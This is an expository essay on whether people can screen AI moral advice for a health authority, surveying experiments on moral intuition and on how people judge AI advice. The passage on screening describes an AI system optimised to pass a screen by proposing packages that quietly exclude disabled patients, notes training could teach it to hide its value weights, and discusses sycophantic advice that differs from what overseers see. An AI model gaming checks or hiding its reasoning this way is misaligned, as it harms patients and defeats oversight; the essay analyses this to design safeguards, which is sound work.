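Constraints sometimes conflict, so that every option breaks one. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. Similarly, a health authority might promise to continue all current treatments and to treat every emergency, then find that it can't afford both. A screen would reject every package, and the authority would have to decide which promise to break. But the screen would still reveal the conflict, and the authority can save its full deliberation for cases like this.

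Many constraints also have exceptions. Chang (2013) explains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that extreme versions of duty-based ethics hold that no amount of benefit can justify breaking a duty, while moderate versions let a duty give way when enough is at stake, such as when breaking it would prevent a nuclear holocaust. A reviewer who accepts a moderate version must ask whether D's benefits are large enough. D yields only 50 more life-years than A, so the answer is easy. If it yielded 50,000 more, the reviewer would have to weigh the duty against the gain, which screening was supposed to avoid. Screening therefore takes the least work when a recommendation is far from the point where an exception might apply.

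People also disagree about what the constraints are. Most would agree that D discriminates, but they may disagree about whether a package discriminates if it gives low priority to patients who would gain few life-years, many of whom happen to be disabled. An authority can save effort by deliberating once about what counts as discrimination, writing down a rule, and applying it to thousands of recommendations. The reviewer can then check whether a package breaks the rule, but this check doesn't show whether the rule is a good one.

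A screen may also reject good advice because it is unfamiliar. If a rule limits the budget to medicines, a reviewer will reject a proposal to repair damp housing for patients with asthma, even if the repairs would help the worst off more than any drug. Such mistakes can outnumber the correct rejections. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are unacceptable, and a screen rejects 90% of these and 10% of the acceptable ones. It will reject 45 unacceptable recommendations and 95 acceptable ones.

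The authority can limit the damage by deliberating on each rejected recommendation instead of treating the rejection as final. It would then examine 140 recommendations closely instead of 1,000, and would miss 5 unacceptable ones. To estimate these rates for a real screen, it would need agreed verdicts on a sample of past cases. People probably agree more often that a recommendation is unacceptable than that it is the best.

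An AI system optimised to pass the screen creates a harder problem. Suppose the screen checks for rules that exclude disabled patients, and the system's objective is to maximise life-years. It might propose a package that offers treatment only at clinics that many disabled patients can't reach. The package passes, and its life-year total is higher because it avoids treating patients who gain fewer life-years.

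Even if such packages are rare, a system that searches for high scores will find them. Suppose that 1% of the packages that pass have a fault the screen can't detect, and that these always score higher than sound ones. A package picked at random from those that pass has a 1% chance of being faulty. If the system generates 100 passing packages and submits the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

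Limiting the search to 10 packages instead of 100 lowers the chance of a faulty submission to just under 10%. The authority can screen for results as well as rules, for example by estimating how many disabled patients each package would treat. Spot checks also find faults quickly when they are this concentrated. If 63% of submissions are faulty, five chosen at random for full deliberation have a better than 99% chance of including at least one faulty package. Spot checks work only if careful deliberation reveals the fault and developers don't also train the system to pass the checks.

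### When screening is enough

Screening is enough when all the remaining options are permissible and the choice among them matters little, or when the choice should be left to the person who asked. If the daughter may either keep her job or leave it to look after her father, she needs an adviser who won't suggest something cruel or leave out an important fact. She doesn't need proof that one choice is better. Courts similarly ask whether an official's decision was reasonable rather than whether it was the best one.

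Some philosophers would set a stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of choice on which an option is justified only if it is at least as good as every other. On that theory, if A and B are incomparable, nobody could justify choosing either. This is hard to accept when the authority has to choose and spending nothing would be worse than either.

A more practical difficulty arises when the authority repeats the same kind of choice. Suppose it chooses between A and B every year for ten years, and the AI system always recommends A. Each recommendation passes the screen. After ten years, patients have gained 10,000 life-years, of which 1,000 went to the worst off. Choosing B every year would have yielded 8,000, with 4,000 for the worst off, and alternating between the two 9,000, with 2,500 for the worst off. A board that found A acceptable in any single year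 might find the ten-year pattern unacceptable. The same problem can arise in a single year if many authorities consult the same system.

A reviewer who looks at one recommendation at a time will miss patterns across them. The authority could add a constraint that applies to the recommendations as a group, such as a minimum share for the worst off over ten years. Setting the minimum requires a value judgment, but checking whether past recommendations met it takes only arithmetic.

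Approving changes one at a time can leave the authority with an option that it should have rejected. Suppose it has funded A+ and the AI system recommends switching to B. The reviewer approves because B is no worse than A+. Later the system recommends switching from B to A, and the reviewer approves again because A is no worse than B. The authority has now exchanged A+ for A, which A+ dominates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome replies to such puzzles that choosing law over a career in music also means choosing law over any less successful career in music. By the same reasoning, an authority that gives up A+ for B has already turned down A. The reviewer can catch the mistake by keeping a list of the packages the authority has given up and checking whether any of them dominates the new recommendation.

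## Experiments on how people evaluate moral arguments

Screening saves effort only if somebody can quickly tell that a recommendation is unacceptable. People often do this by moral intuition, a judgment they make without conscious reasoning and may be unable to explain. Intuitions take only seconds, and if they were also reliable, reviewers could use them to judge arguments they could never have produced themselves.

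Without an answer key, nobody can measure how often moral intuitions are right, but psychologists can test for three things a reliable judge would do: give the same verdict on the same case each time, accept good arguments more often than bad ones, and ignore features that make no moral difference, such as the order of the cases. A judge who fails these tests is unreliable whatever the right answers are, but passing proves little because someone with consistently bad values could pass all three.

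### Evaluating arguments and producing them

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber think that human reasoning works best in conversation. They argue that someone who opens a discussion with a weak argument loses little, because the other person will point out the flaws and the speaker can then improve it, whereas someone who accepts a bad argument may come to believe something false. They therefore predict that people are lazy when they produce arguments and careful when they evaluate other people's. If this is right, people also have a generator–verifier gap.

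*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory by getting people to evaluate their own arguments without knowing it. The researchers gave 237 Americans five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. The participants then saw every problem again with an answer and explanation from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and explanation as somebody else's, and told the participant that they had originally given a different answer.

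About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the argument was their own. Of the 108 in the analysis who had not noticed, 56% rejected it. This group rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. A second experiment with 174 people produced similar figures, 69% and 43%. It also measured how critical people were while producing arguments. When participants had to justify a quick first answer, they abandoned 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, not a significant difference.

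In the first experiment, the participants who had noticed nothing ended up with the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 41% on their first attempt. Part of this gain comes from the design. They first chose among five answers, but later they were in effect choosing between two, one of which was always right, so they did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. If half the arguments that reach a reviewer are good, and the reviewer accepts 59% of the good ones and 34% of the bad ones, about 63% of the accepted arguments will be good.

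These participants also believed that they disagreed with the argument's conclusion, and people evaluate arguments most carefully when they disagree with the conclusion. In earlier research that Trouche and colleagues discuss, people who agreed with a conclusion accepted more of the arguments for it and were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. A board member who already favours option A will probably read the AI system's case for A less critically than a colleague who favours B.

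Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a test in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to change how people evaluated the arguments, although Mercier and Sperber expect it to affect how much effort people put into understanding them.

The experiments on selective laziness used logic problems, not moral ones. An argument for a wrong answer to a logic problem must contain a flaw, which a careful reader can hope to find, but an argument for the wrong choice in a moral tradeoff may not contain one.

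In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had participants read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when participants had extra time to deliberate. This suggests that people can respond to the quality of a moral argument, but need time to do so. A reviewer who stops to reflect also loses some of the time that relying on intuition would save. The evidence comes from a single taboo, so it may not apply to decisions about budgets.

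The evidence from the paper's other experiment is weaker. People who first answered trick questions designed to make them reflect gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, favouring the greatest total benefit. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the paper's results. In one of them, the trick questions did not make people's answers more utilitarian. By contrast, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a more recent study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. An authority that tells its reviewers to reflect may therefore change their verdicts without knowing in which direction or whether the change is an improvement.

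### Choice blindness

The label swap in the logic experiments came from research on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) studied it in moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They approached people walking through a park in Sweden, and 160 agreed to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated statements of general principle, and half rated statements about current issues, such as whether the state should be free to monitor email to fight terrorism.

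A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

Participants caught 47% of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. The missed reversals were large, moving people's apparent opinions by an average of 4.4 points. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

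People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice a reversal than the rest.

Public bodies often make reviewers write down their reasons, partly to show that they have thought about the decision. Choice blindness casts doubt on this evidence, because a reviewer who approved A by ticking the wrong box might still write a fluent defence of A. However, the participants in the park had nothing at stake, and some may have trusted the form more than their memory. An authority could test how stable its reviewers' verdicts are by giving them a few old cases again some weeks later and counting how many verdicts change.

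### Moral dumbfounding

People sometimes keep a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding* in a 2000 study of 30 people that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In their best-known story, siblings Julie and Mark have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer argued against each objection that participants raised.

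In a study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, participants read a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use birth control and come to no harm. An interviewer then challenged the participants' reasons for their judgments. At first 20% said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others eventually said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was. Haidt concluded that moral judgments usually come from intuition and that people look for reasons afterwards.

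Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the participants did have reasons but that the interviewer ruled them out. The 24 undergraduates they questioned tended not to believe that the siblings' actions were harmless. Other people object to incest on principle, whether or not it does harm, but the interviewer accepted only harm as a reason. Once the researchers allowed for both kinds of reason, their estimate of how many people were dumbfounded fell to about zero.

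Later studies also found dumbfounding, but at lower rates than Haidt's figures suggest. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, reported that 20% of participants in one test and 16% in another admitted having no reason for their judgment. The figures rose to 32% and 24% when the researchers also counted people who wrote only that the act was "just wrong" or something similar. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, defend the effect against Royzman's critique. They estimate that his method wrongly excluded people from the count at a rate of 50%, compared with under 10% for their own.

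The 2023 paper tested people outside the West. Participants judged a story, read three counterarguments, and then chose one of three answers: (1) nothing was wrong, (2) the act was wrong but they could think of no reason, or (3) the act was wrong and they could give a reason. The table shows how many chose the second answer. In the trolley story, a person pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. In the Heinz story, a man steals a drug to save his wife. In the cannibalism story, a laboratory assistant eats flesh from a corpse due for disposal.

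| Participants | Trolley | Heinz | Siblings | Cannibalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 Chinese students | 21% | 19% | 17% | 31% |
| 181 Indian adults | 26% | 11% | 18% | 24% |
| 253 adults, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa | 19% | 12% | not tested | not tested |

These rates may be somewhat too high, because participants who said they had a reason then had to type it out. Anyone who learned this from the first story could save effort by denying that they had one. Distraction may also matter. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, found that people can be less likely to give reasons when they have another mental task to do.

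The trolley results matter most for a health authority because the story involves trading some lives against others, not breaking a sexual or dietary taboo. The counterarguments hardly changed anyone's mind. Among the Indian participants, 69% thought that pushing the person was wrong before reading them and 68% did afterwards. This could mean that arguments don't change people's intuitions, or only that these counterarguments were poor.

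When a reviewer can't explain an objection, how an authority should treat it depends partly on who is right about dumbfounding. If Royzman and colleagues are right, the reviewer may be reacting to a risk that the AI system's description leaves out. For example, the reviewer may reasonably disbelieve a statement that a package doesn't harm disabled patients. If McHugh and colleagues are right, some objections have no reason behind them. Either way, the objection justifies a closer look at the package, but a colleague who doesn't share it has nothing to check.

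### The order and wording of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read cases like the trolley problem affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. Philosophers might be expected to have steadier intuitions because they have thought about such cases for years.

Their larger follow-up study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In the Push case, someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker in front of it. In the Drop case, someone uses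 a trapdoor instead of a push.

Participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when they read it first and 4.2 when they had just read Push or Drop, which moved the average from the good side of the scale to the bad side. This is a medium to large effect by the usual conventions (a standardised difference of 0.62). Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who gave Switch the same rating as Push or Drop rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came later.

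The order effects were no smaller among the 77% of the philosophers who already knew these problems and had little left to learn from them. This is evidence against the idea that the order effect is a sign of good reasoning, in which people who read Push first learn something from it and apply it to Switch.

Wording had an even larger effect. In one case, a disease threatened to kill 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths. On the first such choice they saw, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the wording was about deaths, compared with 32% when it was about people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Because the wording was assigned at random, the gap implies that at least roughly half the philosophers would have answered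 differently if they had read the other version.

The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make it reasonable to choose differently depending on the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should know the numbers are exact, yet the effect was no smaller among them. They also point out that answers moved closer to an even split on the second choice, although the literal meaning of the wording was the same.

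Half the participants were told to reflect and to imagine other descriptions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49 for the other participants, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. The experiment did not test whether a day's thought or a long discussion would reduce these effects. In a 2012 study, the order of the cases had changed which general principles philosophers endorsed, but it had no detectable effect on this in the larger study.

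Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a wider range of effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, a man could save five swimmers by luring a shark towards himself, but the shark would kill a fisherman on the way. Some participants rated a sentence saying that the five would be saved, and others rated one saying that the fisherman would be killed. The wording significantly changed laypeople's answers but not the philosophers'. Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result would not be significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. Across all five stories, wording and similar manipulations influenced both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

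Wording is a particular concern for an authority because the AI system writes the text that reviewers read. The system could open its case for A with the 200 extra life-years or with the 300 that the worst off would lose. As a precaution, the authority can randomly assign half the reviewers to each of two versions that differ in order and wording. If the two groups reach different verdicts, the authority learns, even without knowing which option is right, that its reviewers' intuitions can't settle the choice.

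### Taboo tradeoffs

Some people object to making moral tradeoffs at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term *taboo tradeoff* for weighing a value that people regard as sacred, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, people who see an issue in moral terms consider tradeoffs about it impermissible, and framing can sway their judgments.

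In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who could either pay for an expensive operation to save a boy or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, which Tetlock calls a tragic tradeoff, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

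Every health budget involves both kinds of tradeoff, since money that pays for one patient's operation can't pay for another's treatment. The same decision may therefore shock reviewers when the money is described as going to "other hospital needs" and seem sadly necessary when it is described as going to other patients. Outrage is also a poor way to screen AI advice because it can penalise candour. An AI system that states how many life-years it would give up for a given saving invites an objection that it could avoid by omitting the figure. Training the system on reviewers' reactions might teach it to hide its value weights.

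### Where intuition is steadiest

In the boxcar study, participants judged Push to be worse than Switch, and the order of the cases moved the average rating for Push by only 0.3 points, compared with a full point for Switch. The people in the Swedish park were also better at noticing reversals of opinions they held strongly. Intuition therefore seems steadiest when a case strikes people as plainly wrong. Most reviewers would probably object to option D, which excludes disabled patients, no matter how the AI system described it.

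This makes intuition useful as a warning sign, and checking it takes almost no effort. But people can be consistent in their judgments and still be wrong, and they often react strongly to harmless acts that break a taboo as well as to cruel ones. When a reviewer reacts strongly against a recommendation, the authority still has to find out why.

The choice between A and B is more like Switch, where the considerations on each side are close enough that an irrelevant detail can change the verdict. Intuition may be unreliable in unfamiliar cases. McHugh and colleagues propose that people learn to recognise wrongdoing much as they learn other categories, by sorting many examples until it becomes automatic. If so, a reviewer has had little practice judging a kind of policy that nobody has tried. Even practice may not be enough, since philosophers who knew the trolley problem well did no better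 than those who did not.

Large numbers are also hard to judge by intuition, because feelings don't grow in proportion to them. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked each of three groups what they would pay to save a different number of birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Other surveys have found people more responsive to scale, but a reviewer who relied on intuition alone might still react much the same way to a package that yields 10,000 life-years and one that yields 100,000.

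## Experiments in which people judge moral advice from AI

Someone who can't choose between A and B by intuition may still be able to recognise good advice about the choice. If so, an authority could show reviewers the AI system's recommendations without saying who wrote them, and trust the reviewers' ratings. Psychologists have run many experiments of this kind since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

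### Early moral Turing tests

In a Turing test, a computer passes if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. Allen and colleagues proposed a *moral Turing test*, which uses answers to moral questions. A computer could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than a person, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges say which answer is more moral.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. They then paired the best student explanation of each act with GPT-4's first attempt and showed the pairs to 286 American adults. They didn't mention that a computer had written half of the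 explanations, and only seven participants guessed.

For each quality, a participant's score could range from −10, if they preferred the computer's passage in all ten pairs, to +10, if they always preferred the student's. The average was −3.0 for intelligence, −2.1 for agreement and about zero for compassion. Once participants knew that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they identified the computer's passage about 71% of the time.

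Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so participants were often comparing two explanations of a verdict they already accepted. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324 for the other passages. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that participants were responding to style.

### Comparisons with a professional ethicist

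*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. However, GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

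In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) of the Wharton business school avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. For their pilot study, they recruited 100 people online, 69 business students, and 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, one of whom did not respond. None of the participants knew who had written which advice.

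Participants who rated one reply at a time found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's. Those who saw both replies chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for the online participants, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the students, but only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. Eleven experts made these choices, so their result is weak evidence of what experts in general prefer.

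The main experiment randomly divided 642 online participants into three groups and gave each person five dilemmas.

| What participants saw | How often they preferred AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with the authors named | 46.8% |
| Both replies, with the authors hidden | 53.7% |

People seem more willing to take moral advice from AI after they have read some. But part of the rise from 27.4% may come from a change of question, because the researchers asked the first group whose advice they would want and the other two groups which reply was more useful. In four of the dilemmas, participants liked the AI less after reading its advice. In these cases, Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

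The second and third groups answered the same question about the same replies, so naming the authors must have caused the difference of about seven percentage points between them. Giving Appiah's advice extra weight because of his experience may be reasonable, but the rating then measures more than the quality of the text.

### What a blind preference can show

None of these studies could check whether the raters were right. Dillion and colleagues asked raters how correct the advice was, but had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so the ratings measure how expert and persuasive the advice seemed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that such results need to be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

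Suppose one of the two replies to each dilemma is better, and raters pick the better one 70% of the time. If they choose the AI's reply 57% of the time, the AI must have given the better reply in 67.5% of the dilemmas, since 0.675 × 0.7 + 0.325 × 0.3 = 0.57. Now suppose instead that smooth writing misleads the raters, so they pick the better reply only 30% of the time. The same 57% would then mean the AI gave the better reply in only 32.5% of the dilemmas. Recruiting more raters would make the 57% more precise but would not show which supposition is true.

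If neither reply is better, the 57% shows only which one people preferred. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that when the Wharton researchers wrote to Appiah, he attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training. Advice close to what most readers already believe would tend to score well, whether or not those beliefs were right.

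### Guessing who wrote the advice

Raters can still guess who wrote a piece of advice when the author's name is hidden. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, studied how these guesses relate to agreement. It used 60 scenarios of three types. Non-moral scenarios involved choices such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Impersonal moral scenarios involved indirect harm, as in the Switch case, and personal moral scenarios involved direct harm, as in the Push case.

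Thirty people answered yes or no to each scenario and wrote a short justification. The researchers also collected 30 answers per scenario from each of two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Another 230 people then each read about 45 answers, roughly half of them written by AI. For each answer, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

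Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% when they came from davinci-003, compared with 50% by chance. The AI answers were longer, had fewer typing errors and used "I" less often, and participants relied on all three clues. A third group read davinci-002 answers after another model had shortened them and added errors. This group's accuracy on the personal moral scenarios was below 60% but still better than chance.

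Participants showed no overall preference for answers written by people. The table shows how their agreement with an answer differed by its actual author and by the author they believed had written it, for the first two groups combined. The differences are standardised, so 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Type of scenario | By actual author | By believed author |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Agreed more with people (0.58) | Agreed more with supposed people (0.67) |
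| Impersonal moral | No significant difference (0.19) | Agreed more with supposed people (0.31) |
| Personal moral | Agreed more with AI (0.49) | Agreed more with supposed people (0.50) |

In the personal moral scenarios, participants agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's, but less with answers they thought came from the AI. Both results are possible because participants often guessed the source wrong and tended to attribute AI answers they liked to people. The results are less certain than the combined figures suggest, because when the models were analyzed separately, the preference for AI answers was significant only for davinci-003, and the preference for answers attributed to people was significant only for davinci-002.

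Garcia and colleagues interpret the last column as a bias against AI. But the participants formed their own beliefs about who wrote each answer, so disliking an answer might have led them to conclude that a machine wrote it. The Wharton experiment is better evidence of bias because the researchers decided at random who saw the authors' names. On either interpretation, an authority can't treat a reviewer's agreement as a pure measure of quality, because it is correlated with the reviewer's guess about the author.

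Participants also tended to disagree with answers that used words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", and to agree with answers that used "murder". They took cost-benefit language as a sign that AI had written the answer, although the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes related research in which people expected AI to favour the greatest total benefit and trusted it less for doing so. Reviewers might therefore mark down a case for A that mentions 200 extra life-years partly because it sounds like AI. However, participants may have been objecting to the verdicts rather than the words, since the words often appeared in scenarios where most people rejected the sacrifice.

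### Effects on moral judgment

Advice can change people's minds in either direction. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer depended on how they worded the question. They kept three answers in favour and three against, and showed each participant one of them alongside a trolley problem. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

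Participants' judgments followed the advice. In the version of the trolley problem that involves pushing someone off a bridge, the majority view depended on which advice people had read. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference. Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read.

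If the question in this experiment has a right answer, participants who read advice against it were less likely to reach it than those who read advice for it, whichever answer is right. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled both the advice and its source, and people who take in advice are probably easier to influence. The direction of the influence can also change when a company updates its model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known trolley problems became more favourable to sacrificing one person from one version to the next.

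*Justification optional* reports an experiment in which 1,269 participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human adviser. If participants had been judging the reasons, good ones should have made the advice more persuasive.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found much the same in everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In one of its three studies, an AI model first gave some participants inappropriate, rambling advice, but this did not make its later advice on the dilemmas less persuasive. In another, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. The recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, but absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

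This counts against Driver's suggestion that people can recognise a moral expert by how convincing their explanations are. Readers like these might screen out advice that rests on nonsense. But if a good argument for A moves them no more than a bare recommendation of A, their acceptance is weak evidence that the argument is good.

Distrusting an AI system doesn't stop people from being influenced by its advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dispute in their lives with a *sycophantic* AI system, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. The more explicit warning labels slightly reduced trust in the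 system but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people.

### Effects on conduct

Changing someone's opinion about a trolley problem doesn't always change their behaviour. The lottery experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* tested behaviour with real donations. Its 572 participants included the human advisers. Advice recipients rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The transcripts support the sycophancy rating. ChatGPT endorsed the recipient's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it.

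Average donations were £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the evidence that ChatGPT had no effect is weak, so its advice may have reduced donations slightly.

Donations may have been similar partly because the advisers who suggested an amount gave similar figures, averaging £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for people. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation its advice moved towards the user's view. An overseer who checks an AI system by asking it single questions may therefore approve advice that users never receive.

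In other experiments, advice has changed how people behave. In one that the paper cites, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from AI or a person. Disclosing that advice comes from AI doesn't seem to help. Rotterdam School of Management reports that people who knew that unethical advice came from AI behaved no differently from those who didn't. The lottery conversations may have had less effect because ChatGPT mostly endorsed what people already planned to do.

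### Willingness to say "I don't know"

AI advice may also affect whether people reach a verdict at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using factual rather than moral questions. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

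In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no access to AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. When the advice appeared automatically, it fell from 35% to 1%.

In another of the experiments, access to AI without money at stake raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. In some conditions, the researchers paid ten cents for a correct answer and deducted ten cents for a wrong one. With these incentives, participants asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

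Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know it was wrong, and someone who has found AI helpful on other subjects could reasonably expect it to know about films. The results show more clearly that people had trouble noticing when the advice was unreliable, which the researchers could establish only because the advice could be checked against the films.

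Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for moral questions, on which people often have views of their own. If it does carry over, it would matter most when the options are hard to compare. A board member who can't rank A and B may be right to say so, but might stop saying so after reading a fluent recommendation of A. The authority could ask members to record a verdict, including "can't say", before they see the recommendation. Members would then have to deliberate first, so the recommendation would give them a second opinion but wouldn't save them that work.

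## Tests that score AI moral reasoning with rubrics

Someone rating moral advice as a whole can be swayed by its length, its tone or a guess about who wrote it. Narrower questions should reduce this bias. For example, a reviewer can say whether the AI system's argument mentions the worst-off patients, whether or not they like the argument overall. Some researchers now test AI models this way, using a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are graded separately and often weighted. More commonly, tests score mainly the model's verdict.

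### Why matching verdicts is not enough

Most of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed used tests that compare an AI's verdicts with reference answers, which might come from paid online workers or from experts. Only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched the reference answer.

If most of the people who supply the reference answers prefer option A, a model that recommends B gets no marks, however good its reasons. Majority answers can also contradict each other. Suppose a three-member board agrees to reject A if the worst off deserve extra weight and A neglects them badly, and to keep it otherwise. One member accepts both conditions and would reject A. Another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second, so both would keep A. Most members accept each condition, yet most would keep A. A model that matched the majority on all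 three questions would get full marks for an inconsistent position.

A model can also reach an acceptable verdict for bad reasons. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has memorised what people say about famous dilemmas may do well on those dilemmas and badly on a new one.

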